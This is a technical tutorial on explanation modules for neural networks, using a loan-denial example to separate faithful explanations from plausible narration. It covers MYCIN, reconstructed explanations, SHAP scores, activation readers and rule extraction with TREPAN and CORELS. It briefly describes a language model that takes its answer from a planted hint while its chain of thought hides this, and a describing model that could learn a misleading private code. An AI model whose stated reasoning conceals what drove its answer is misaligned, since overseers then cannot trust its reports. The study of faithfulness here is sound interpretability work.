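# Explanation Modules Beside Neural Networks: Building Them and Testing Whether They Explain or Narrate

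## What an explanation module does, and when its output is narration

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of small numerical steps, none of which is expressed as a reason. People who have to act on the output or answer for it usually want reasons, so developers often add a second component beside the network to produce them.

Take a bank that scores loan applications with a neural network. One applicant has held her job for eight months and spends 43 per cent of her income on existing debts. The network's output is "deny", and a second component prints three lines:

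1. If debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, the debt burden is high.
2. If the debt burden is high and the applicant has held her job for less than a year, the risk of default is high.
3. If the risk of default is high, deny the loan.

Each of the three lines is sensible credit policy, the facts about the applicant are right, and the conclusion follows, so together they explain well why a bank might refuse her. They would still be wrong about why this bank did if the network had learned from old records that people in her postcode tend to default, and would have approved the same application from another postcode.

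The network in this example is the decision model, the neural network or other opaque model whose output somebody wants explained. The explanation module is the component that prints the reasons. Its three lines form a rule chain, a sequence of if-then steps leading from facts about the input to the decision. Explanation modules take several forms. A symbolic reasoner derives conclusions from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a rule list, that a developer fits to imitate the decision model's outputs. A narrator is a language model that receives another model's decision, along with scores for the input features, and puts both into prose. The scores are often SHAP values, each of which estimates how far one feature moved a particular prediction up or down. When the decision model is itself a language model, there may be no separate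 module, and people read its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, as the explanation.

### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the loan case, the three rules are plausible but unfaithful, while "denied because of the postcode" is faithful but would strike most loan officers as a poor reason. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, mention the extreme case of printing all the network's weights as the explanation, which leaves nothing out but which no one could follow.

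Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a simpler model gives the same output as the decision model, whatever the reasons behind those outputs. Suppose the bank fits a rule list to debt and job tenure, and the list agrees with the network on 95 applications in 100 because people in the unlucky postcode tend to carry more debt. The list's fidelity is 95 per cent, but the cause it gives for our applicant's denial is still wrong. The postcode sentence is faithful in her case, but as a rule for all applicants it would match the network far less often, since the network denies other people on other grounds. High fidelity doesn't make an explanation plausible either. Four hundred rules with thresholds like "income below 31,417" may match a network almost perfectly without persuading anyone.

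Narration is an explanation that would read the same if the network had reached its decision differently. If the bank switched to a network that ignores postcodes and actually weighs debt and job tenure, the new network might deny this application too. An explanation module that receives only the application and the word "deny" would then print the same three lines. They would now be correct, but by luck, and a reader could not tell from the text which network was running. An explanation can also be unfaithful without being narration. A module that measures the network's internal activity with a badly calibrated instrument will print different reasons for the two networks and may be wrong about both.

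Narration need not be plausible either, as when a letter says only that an application "does not meet our criteria". Even perfect fidelity may not rule out narration. Two networks could agree on every possible application and still differ inside, and a surrogate fitted to their outputs would be identical for both, with 100 per cent fidelity. Whether that surrogate is a narration depends on how fine a difference in the computation one cares about. It is probably good enough for a regulator who wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions, but not for an engineer looking for a fault inside the network.

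A counterfactual edit is a change to the input that tests whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Here, one would change the postcode but not the debts, then change the debts but not the postcode. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the decision model's outputs. Madsen and colleagues class it as a measure of usefulness to people, which they separate from measures of how well an explanation reflects the model. They expect some tension between the two, because more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less.

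### MYCIN printed the rules it had used

Early expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, could explain themselves faithfully by displaying the rules they were using. The best known is MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose infectious diseases and recommend drugs. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. According to the project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the rule under consideration as LISP code. The group then saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. In a survey the group ran almost ten years later, 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for a clinical advice program, which suggests that the group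 had judged its users well.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes MYCIN's explanation mechanism in detail. The mechanism depended on a uniform way of writing rules. MYCIN's developers composed every rule from a library of 60 primitives, and each primitive had an English template with blanks to fill. Rule 9, for example, translates as: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that it is *Neisseria*. During a consultation, the program also built a history tree. Each node held a goal, the questions and rules the program had tried to reach it, and why any rule had failed.

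In a sample session, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists the facts already established (a gram-negative stain, a rod shape, an ability to grow with or without oxygen) and displays rule 37, which combines them with the missing one. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism, and displays rule 3. The HOW command moves down the tree instead, to show how a finding was established. When the doctor asks about the oxygen finding, the program cites rule 27. When he asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

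An explanation like this is not narration because, unless the templates have a bug, the rule on the screen is the rule the program executed. If an engineer edits rule 37, both the reasoning and the explanation change.

It could still be a poor explanation. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, lists complaints that the novice and the system's designer got the same text, and that rules used only for bookkeeping or efficiency appeared among the medical ones. William Clancey found a more serious fault when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under seven because the drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. The specialists knew it, but the program did not need it to reach the right conclusion. Long chains of reasoning made matters worse. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach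 to Expert System Explanations*, cite as an important early finding that people cannot easily understand a program's reasoning from a paraphrase of it.

### Explanations built separately, on purpose

Michael Wick and William Thompson argued, first in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and then at length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), that a trace suits the engineer who maintains the system. An end user often needs an explanation that substantially reorganises the reasoning and adds supporting information, and they considered producing one a problem-solving task in its own right. Wick's *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) separates the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which the explanation process presents afterwards. He compares this to how human specialists remember only part of how they solved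 a problem and, when asked, fill the gaps with related knowledge, for instance from textbooks. Wick suspects that this freedom is part of the reason human explanations are good.

The two men built a prototype called REX, which Lacave and Diez (2004) describe in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*. The expert system produced clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which to pass on. The explanation component then searched its own domain knowledge for concepts that justified those clues, and a last component turned the result into English. How closely the explanation followed the reasoning was adjustable, and at the loosest setting the explanation had to preserve very little of the reasoning. Wick acknowledged that if a strategy was too complicated for the user, the system could substitute a more understandable one when it explained the solution. Fennel and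 Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, accepted that an explanation need not mirror the whole reasoning process, but wanted it to convey at least a feeling for the structure of the problem and the way the program searched.

Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993) describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans for machining metal parts without using the solver's trace. When a user asks why the plan sets a certain cutting speed, RIETO collects the rules in its knowledge base that are relevant to cutting speed, keeps those that apply to the workpiece and agree with the rest of the plan, and presents the most specific one. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that requiring agreement biases the selection towards the plan being explained. However, if no applicable rule agrees, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists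 the rules that favour a different one.

Kühn and Birk also considered whether a purely reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They accept this objection for system developers, who need the trace to check that the program applies its knowledge correctly. But they argue that end users mainly want to know whether the plan is good. An explanation misleads these users if it supports a solution far from the best one; how far that solution is from the solver's actual one matters less. The tool can also use knowledge that the solver had to ignore in order to finish, because it examines one detail at a time.

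This argument is reasonable, and may well be enough for a machinist judging a plan. But it depends on the explanation tool's arguments leading to better solutions than the solver's, which is easier to believe when both work from the same knowledge base, as they did here, than when the solver is a neural network. Kühn and Birk also acknowledge that nothing guarantees the program will apply the displayed knowledge to similar problems in future. The refused loan applicant faces this problem, since she may pay off her debts, stay in her job for another year, apply again and get the same answer.

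The case is stronger for teaching. Southwick compares explanations that a car-repair program might give for blaming a clogged fuel filter. A trace would show that the engine spluttered and that the program has a rule linking spluttering to the filter. A "deep" explanation would state that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A learner gets more from the deep explanation, which is about cars and so stays true whatever the program did. But Southwick warns that some explanations leave people content with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables people to act on a conclusion or refute it.

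### A network trained to rationalize

MYCIN's developers could print the rules it had used instead of reconstructing its reasoning. The trace of a neural network is a mass of arithmetic, so almost any explanation in ordinary language involves some reconstruction. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) embraced this in *Rationalization*. They aimed to explain a program's moves as if a human had made them. The program played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They wrote that these "rationalizations" need not accurately reflect the program's true decision process, though they should give some insight into what it was doing.

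The researchers had 12 people play the game while thinking aloud, which yielded 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a translation network to produce a sentence from the grammar when given the state before a move, the move and the state after it. On three maps of differing difficulty, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 78, 69 and 80 per cent of the time, while a baseline that always chose the most common rule was right about 20 per cent of the time at best. These figures measure agreement with what human players would say in that position, not how the playing program picked its move, because the translation network received no information about that. Its output is narration by design, since two programs that chose the same move by entirely different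 methods would get the same sentence.

Ehsan and colleagues showed 53 adults videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its action ("I will move right") and one displayed numerical utility values. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot highest for satisfaction and the numerical one lowest, with significant differences between every pair. One participant said the explanations let them get into the robot's mind. Strictly, the explanations reflected the thinking of the people who had played Frogger for the training data. The utility values were presumably the closest of the three to what the program had computed.

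Ehsan and colleagues present rationalization as fast and accessible, suited to people working alongside a robot in real time, but acknowledge that other techniques may have to supplement it where accuracy matters. They also propose a follow-up that should make builders uneasy, in which researchers would add more and more error to the rationalizations to find out how inaccurate they can become before people's confidence and rapport suffer.

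### What a faithful explanation has to satisfy

Since satisfaction doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, builders need another criterion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable definition. An explanation is faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is a simplified account that keeps only the parts that affected the output and the relations between them, so a faithful explanation doesn't have to list every internal step. The paper breaks this definition into four conditions.

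*Causal relevance* applies to individual steps. If replacing a step with its negation does not change the answer, the step is irrelevant and should not be in the explanation.

*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model calculates the third side as 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If someone adds a false hint to the question that 5, 12 and 13 make 32, a model may still present the same steps as its derivation but take the answer 32 from the hint without mentioning it.

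*Completeness* means that the explanation includes all the critical causes. If the bank's network weighed both debt and postcode, the three printed rules would be incomplete because they include debt but omit postcode. A reader who relied on them would mispredict the decision for an applicant with the same debts but a different postcode.

*Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

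Barez and colleagues are discussing chains of thought, which come before the answer, so an experimenter can alter a sentence and see what follows. A separate explanation module usually produces its text after the decision. When it does, negating a printed rule can't change the decision, even if the rule is accurate. To test the rule, the experimenter has to change the input it refers to, such as the applicant's job tenure.

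Soundness differs from the other conditions because it concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the explanation matches the causes of the output. If a model reasoned badly, a faithful report of its reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues accept this and say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but a few lines later they call the conditions jointly necessary, which fits poorly with that concession. They are clearer in their short summary, where they describe a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. This definition does not require the model's reasoning to be correct. They keep soundness on the list because one sometimes wants a model whose reasoning is both correct and readable, which requires soundness.

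This matters when building an explanation module because a symbolic reasoner with a well-made knowledge base will tend to produce sound chains, whatever the network did. If the network denied the loan because of a postcode, a faithful explanation has to cite the postcode, however embarrassing that is. A module that cites respectable credit policy instead gives a sounder but less faithful explanation. Readers can often check soundness from the text alone. If a chain of thought gives the triangle's long side as 16 cm and then adds it in as 13, anyone can spot the error and infer that some of the work happened outside the text. The other conditions, relevance, dependence and completeness, need evidence about the network itself. Whether an explanation module can meet them other than by luck depends on what information it receives from the network.

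## Trace what the explanation module can see

Before running any experiment, a builder can find out what information an explanation module receives by drawing the data flow. The diagram has a box for the decision model, a box for the explanation module, and an arrow for everything that passes into the module. In the simplest arrangement, the module receives only the input and the decision model's output. In others, it also receives feature scores such as SHAP values, or it reads the network's internal activity. Sometimes the module makes the decision itself, and the bank acts on its output.

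The drawing should include what developers used to build the module. Training on human explanations gives a module information about what people find reasonable, whereas fitting it to thousands of the network's outputs gives it information about the network.

### Two networks, one explanation

In *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2020) define an explanation as a blend of the input and the output, E = g(x, f(x)), where x is the input, f is the decision model and g is the explanation module. They expect such explanations to be linked to the network's internal states, but the formula does not guarantee this.

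Suppose a loan applicant has three late payments and a debt ratio of 0.45, and lives in district D. The bank could be running either of two networks:

- Network A denies the loan if the applicant lives in district D, and otherwise approves it.
- Network B denies the loan if the applicant has at least two late payments and a debt ratio above 0.40, and otherwise approves it.

Both deny this application. The explanation module receives the application and the word "deny", and prints:

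1. If an applicant has two or more late payments, the payment record is poor.
2. If the debt ratio exceeds 0.40, the debt burden is high.
3. If the payment record is poor and the debt burden is high, deny the loan.

The chain is right about B and wrong about A. The module could not have done better, because f_A(x) = f_B(x) = deny, so it receives the pair (x, deny) in both cases. If the module is deterministic, it returns the same text for both, so g(x, f_A(x)) = g(x, f_B(x)). If it has a random element, as language models usually do, the wording may vary, but each possible text is as likely under A as under B. The text therefore gives a reader no evidence about which network made the decision.

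Replacing g with a larger language model or a more careful set of rules doesn't help, because the argument holds for every g. If the module gave the district as the reason instead, it would be right about A and wrong about B. It could print something true of both, such as that the denial is consistent with the bank's policy on debt, but that wouldn't explain why the network denied the loan. If the developers know that the bank runs B, they can write a module whose explanations are correct, but the information comes from the developers, and the explanations will go wrong without warning when the bank switches to A.

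Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, similarly argue that plausibility is the dominant property of text generators that learn from human-written explanations, and that nothing guarantees their faithfulness. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a user of a remote service cannot determine which features it used from a single decision with a single explanation.

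A module that sees a network's answers on many inputs is in a better position than one that sees a single answer. If an applicant with the same payments and debts lives in district E, A approves the loan and B denies it, so anyone who can submit both applications can tell the networks apart. But some networks can't be told apart by any number of such queries. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a small network whose four units feed back into one another, and a simple chain without feedback that responds to every input with the same output probabilities after the same delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay provide no evidence about which of the two is running, no matter how many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives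 the same odds after about four.

Several published tests of faithfulness rest on an assumption that rules out such pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this "Model Assumption" without defending it. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. By this standard, a module that correctly told the feedback network from the chain would fail, and one that printed the same text for both could pass.

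Ordinary training also produces networks that agree on the answer but differ inside. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. Each model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and all ten did so 91 to 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between words, with outputs from a prompt that called for the other name. They looked for the smallest set of heads that would switch the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five.

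### A reasoner with its own knowledge base

A symbolic reasoner beside a network can easily end up in the same position as the loan module. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) proposed such a reasoner in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* They call a system opaque if users cannot see how it maps inputs to outputs, and interpretable if users can study the mapping mathematically. A comprehensible system may be opaque inside, but it emits symbols along with its output, such as the names of objects it has detected in a photograph of a factory. The user still has to work out how the symbols support the output, which Doran and colleagues considered dangerous because analysts with different background knowledge may arrive at different explanations. They therefore proposed adding a reasoning engine with a domain knowledge base to combine the symbols and deduce how they relate to the decision. The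 engine's method of searching for a derivation does not determine what information it has about the network.

Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, objected that nothing connects the knowledge base to the network. If the user supplies the rules, the explanation covers "what the black box should have learned, and not what it actually learned". The loan example supports their objection. Suppose network A emits the symbols "three late payments", "debt ratio 0.45" and "district D" together with its denial. A knowledge base written by credit specialists has rules about payments and debt but probably none about districts, so the reasoner derives the denial from payments and debt. The symbols list what the network registered but don't show which items affected its output.

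Bennetot and colleagues sort designs by the source of the rules and by the component that gives the final output. Their verdicts are as follows:

| | Rules supplied from outside | Rules drawn from the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoner gives the final output** | Does not explain the network or reveal its reasoning mistakes | Explains the network and reveals its reasoning mistakes |
| **Network gives the final output** | Does not explain the network, but reveals its reasoning mistakes | No verdict given |

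The lower left cell describes the proposal of Doran and colleagues, which has some value. If an applicant from district D has no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.20, network A denies the loan but the rules support approval. The bank can tell from this conflict that either the network or the rule book is wrong, but not that the district is the cause. For the applicant with three late payments, the network and the rules agree, so the module gives a plausible explanation even though the network made its decision for other reasons.

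When the reasoner gives the final output from outside rules, the explanation matches the reasoning that produced the result. But Bennetot and colleagues point out that it covers only what to conclude from the features the network detected, not why the network detected them. This design also gives up whatever the network could have contributed beyond detecting features. A surrogate rule list extracted from the network would belong in the cell without a verdict, and whether it explains anything depends on how the developer obtained the rules.

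Bennetot and colleagues favour the upper right cell. They would extract rules from one network and use them to constrain the training of another. Their example program writes captions for images, using a knowledge base which records that "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior" are interchangeable words for a person. In their sample explanation, the program recognises a person, lists the four types and reports that it is confident of "man". They also warn that a captioning network may write "senior" whenever it detects a park bench. The sample explanation would not reveal that bias, because the knowledge base relates words to other words and contains nothing about what in the image led to the choice. They hoped to remove the bias through training, and left the evaluation to future work. They also write of filling the knowledge base "from the data" as if this were the same as drawing it from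 the network, but a network can learn something other than the pattern a person would extract from the same data.

Besold, who co-proposed the attached reasoner, and the philosopher Uckelman argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) that a practical explanation only has to approximate the truth, but must be relevant to the question and enable the person to act in a more informed way. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm output "no" gives her a reason without any understanding. This standard is more lenient than faithfulness, but the payments-and-debt chain still fails it when network A made the decision, because paying off debts would not change A's answer.

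### What feature scores add

SHAP values give the module information about how the network responds to other inputs. The method replaces some of the applicant's values with those of other applicants, then restores them one at a time and records how the output changes. A feature's score is its average effect over all the orders in which the values can be restored.

We can work out the scores for the two loan networks by hand, counting "deny" as 1 and "approve" as 0. Suppose a fifth of applicants live in district D, a fifth have at least two late payments and a fifth have a debt ratio above 0.40, all independently. Network A's average output is 0.2 and its output for our applicant is 1, so the district gets the whole difference of 0.8. Network B's average output is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Restoring the late payments first raises this from 0.04 to 0.2, a gain of 0.16. Restoring them after the debt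 ratio raises it from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8. The late payments get the average of these two gains, 0.48. The debt ratio also gets 0.48 by the same calculation, and the district gets 0. A module that receives these scores can tell A from B if it uses them.

However, the scores don't determine a rule chain. A network C could start at −0.2, add 0.6 for two or more late payments and another 0.6 for a debt ratio above 0.40, and deny the loan if the total exceeds 0.3. If a developer applies SHAP to C's total for our applicant, payments and debt get 0.48 each, as with B. But C denies a loan for either problem alone, because 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.3, whereas B requires both. The "and" in the printed chain is therefore correct only for B, but the scores are the same for both networks, so a module can't use them to choose between the rules.

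Thackshanaramana (2026) observes in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* that SHAP depends on the network only through its mapping from inputs to outputs, so networks that agree on every possible input get identical scores. Networks that agree only on the available data can get different ones. Across 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions, and the rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4 per cent of cases. In one example, two models rate the same defendant high-risk, but the top factor is prior convictions for one and age for the other. Thackshanaramana calls this an "Explanation Lottery", and it is a real problem for an institution that picks a model without looking at the explanations. But if the two models do respond differently to age, their explanations should differ. A module that saw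 only the defendant's file and the label would give the same explanation for both models even if they relied on different factors, so its agreement would be worthless as evidence of how they work.

Differences between scores can also come from the scoring method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes two SHAP runs on the same trained model and the same denied loan. The first highlighted the credit amount and existing credit lines, among other features, and the second highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in a source of randomness, such as their starting weights. Networks that assigned the same class to the same input could get different feature scores, but Apicella and colleagues caution that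 this does not prove that the networks' internal mechanisms differ.

### Reading the network's internal activity

A module can also receive activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. These can distinguish networks that behave identically, as He and colleagues showed with their recordings. But the original argument still applies to whatever the module does not receive. If r is everything the module receives, then E = g(r), so two networks that produce the same r get the same explanation. He and colleagues found that leaving even one unit unrecorded could make different mechanisms indistinguishable. Even with complete access, several accounts may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that one small network contained many subnetworks that each performed its task perfectly, and that each subnetwork had several valid interpretations.

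A module may also receive activations and make little use of them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods in which one language model puts another's activations into words, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3, a method that trains the reading model for this task answered 64 per cent correctly on average, and a method without such training answered 38 per cent. Llama 3 given only the original text also scored 64 per cent. With Ministral, the text-only baseline scored 68 per cent and beat both methods. Li and colleagues also reconstructed much of the input text from the activations, so a reading model may recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge. When the reading model knew things that the other model did not, it fabricated answers from that knowledge.

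A loan module could fail in the same way. It might recover the late payments and the debt ratio from network A's activations, then write an explanation based on sensible credit policy. Builders should therefore run the module without the activations. If the explanations are just as good, the activations are contributing little to them.

Natural language autoencoders make the text depend more directly on the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow more accurate reconstructions. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the method uses this indirect test because nobody knows what an activation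 encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the describing model wrote "concerned about debt" whenever network A registered district D, the reconstructing model could learn this code and recover the right activation every time, but the text would mislead a human reader. The developers start from readable summaries and penalise drift from that style, which makes a private code less likely but doesn't make the descriptions true. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training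 signal keeps the gain in usefulness and limits the increase in unsupported details.

### Causing the decision and describing it

People often confuse whether an explanation caused a decision with whether it describes the decision accurately. When network B denies the loan and a separate module prints the payments-and-debt chain, the chain is accurate but has no influence on the decision, because it was written afterward. That lack of influence matters to a bank that wants its written policy to govern its lending, but not to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

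In the remaining arrangement, the module's output is the decision. Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, built an image classifier that never receives the image. It asks a second network yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object is furry or has whiskers, and chooses a class from the answers alone. The answers therefore cause the classification, but they don't show why the second network answered "yes" to "furry". Alaniz and Akata trained that network on attributes that people had assigned to whole classes of object, not to individual pictures. It could learn to recognise a dog by any cue, including the background, and then report the attributes of dogs. This design illustrates why Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

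The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the bank has a network read each application and set two flags, "poor payment record" and "high debt burden", and a fixed rule denies the loan when both are set. The printed chain is now a cause of the decision, since clearing either flag would change it. But if the network learned to set both flags for everyone in district D, the chain omits the main reason. For the applicant with three late payments, the flags match the facts, so nothing looks wrong. The builder has to draw the data flow again for the network that sets the flags and look for an arrow from the district field. Deleting that field removes the direct route, but other fields, such as the applicant's employer, may still reveal where she lives.

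## Building rule chains with a symbolic module

A module can produce rule chains in three main ways: by searching a knowledge base for rules that lead to the network's output, by fitting rules to many of the network's outputs, or by proving which input features determine the output. Searching requires only one output, fitting requires hundreds or thousands, and proving requires the network's complete definition.

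### Searching backwards from the decision

In derivation search, the program takes the network's output as its goal and looks for rules that conclude it. The conditions of those rules become new goals, and the program continues until every goal is supported by facts about the input. MYCIN also worked backwards from goals, but it did so to reach a conclusion, whereas derivation search only finds support for the conclusion the network has already supplied.

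The developer first decides which facts to take from the input and which rules to write. Suppose the bank's credit specialists supply five rules:

1. If an applicant has two or more late payments, the payment record is poor.
2. If the debt ratio exceeds 0.40, the debt burden is high.
3. If the applicant has held her job for less than a year, her income is insecure.
4. If the payment record is poor and the debt burden is high, deny the loan.
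5. If income is insecure and the debt burden is high, deny the loan.

The applicant has three late payments, a debt ratio of 0.45 and eight months in her job, and she lives in district D. The network's output is "deny". The program finds that rules 4 and 5 both conclude "deny the loan" and tries rule 4 first. Rule 4 requires a poor payment record, which follows from rule 1 and the three late payments, and a high debt burden, which follows from rule 2 and the ratio of 0.45. Every branch ends in a fact, so rules 1, 2 and 4 form a derivation. If the program continues, it tries rule 5, which requires the conclusions of rules 2 and 3. The debt ratio again satisfies rule 2 and the eight months satisfy rule 3, so rules 2, 3 and 5 form another, equally valid derivation.

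The payments-and-debt chain implies that a better payment record would help the applicant, while the job-and-debt chain implies that she should wait four months. If the bank runs network B from the previous section, which denies applicants with two or more late payments and a debt ratio above 0.40, only the payments-and-debt chain is right. If it runs network A, which denies everyone in district D, both are wrong. A program that stops at the first chain it completes will print the payments-and-debt chain only because rule 4 comes before rule 5 in the file.

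In *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021) faced this choice with a network that classifies molecules by whether they cause mutations. They used a rule learner and a chemistry ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, to find descriptions that separate the molecules the network labels mutagenic from the others. For a single molecule, a reasoner then assembles a justification, a set of statements that together imply the description but no longer do if any one is removed. In one example, the molecule contains a certain structure, the structure is a type of five-atom ring, and containing a five-atom ring is one of the learned descriptions. When several justifications hold for the same molecule, they keep the one with the fewest statements and leave open which would explain best. Choosing the shortest would not settle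 the loan case, where both chains have three rules.

The researchers also check the justification against the network using a separate tool, GNNExplainer, which picks out the atoms and bonds that most influenced the classification. They calculate what share of the parts cited in the justification GNNExplainer also picked out. They call this share fidelity, though it measures overlap between two explanations, not agreement between outputs. Fidelity is a better basis than length for choosing a derivation because it uses evidence about the network, but the researchers acknowledge that they assume GNNExplainer represents the network's decision-making well.

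A loan module could do the same with SHAP values. Network B's values were 0.48 each for late payments and debt ratio and zero for all other features, so the module would drop the job-and-debt chain. Network A's values were zero for everything except the district, which neither chain mentions, so the module should report that it has no supported explanation.

Developers should also make the program search for the opposite decision. If a sixth rule approves anyone whose savings cover the loan, and this applicant's do, a program that only looks for "deny" will miss the conflict. When no derivation exists, adding rules until one does would discard the main benefit of an outside rule book, which is that it can show where the network departs from policy, even though it cannot explain the network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, warns that explanations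 built on ontologies inherit the ontologies' gaps and biases.

### Fitting rules to the network's outputs

To build a surrogate, a developer runs a set of loan applications through the network and labels each with the network's decision, ignoring whether the applicant repaid. An ordinary rule-learning program then fits a decision tree or rule list to those labels.

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a widely cited method, TREPAN. A conventional tree-building program runs short of examples as it moves down the tree, because each split divides the data again. TREPAN can generate more. At each node it makes up inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and asks the network to classify them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split. It expands the most promising node first, scoring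 each node n as

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already matches the network there. The splits may have an "m-of-n" form, such as "at least two of the following: late payments, a high debt ratio, less than a year in the job". TREPAN stops splitting a node when the examples there almost certainly belong to one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

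On four datasets, TREPAN's trees matched their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8 per cent and a conventional tree 71.0 per cent. One weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it makes up inputs, so it may produce a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The tree may then partly describe how the network treats impossible cases.

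CORELS, by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produces an ordered list in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. One example predicts that a person will reoffend if he is a man aged 18 to 20, or else if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or else if the person has more than three; otherwise it predicts no reoffending. Angelino and colleagues meant such lists to replace opaque models, but a developer can turn CORELS into a surrogate builder by giving it the network's outputs as labels. It minimises

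misclassification + λK,

where misclassification is the share of cases on which the list gets the label wrong, K is the number of rules and λ is a penalty for length. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least one case in 100 to earn its place.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates a limit on how well any completed version could score, and discards the list if that limit is worse than the score of the best complete list so far. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably the best for the given data and candidate conditions. On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about 10 minutes.

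That proof covers how well the list matches the network's labels, not how the network produced them. Other lists may match them almost as well. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the near-optimal lists. A developer who publishes only one has usually passed over others.

Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity:

fidelity(c) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)]

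Here X is a set of inputs, |X| is the number of inputs, b is the decision model and c is the surrogate. The bracketed term is 1 when b and c give the same output and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every x in X. X should contain only inputs the developer did not use to fit the surrogate.

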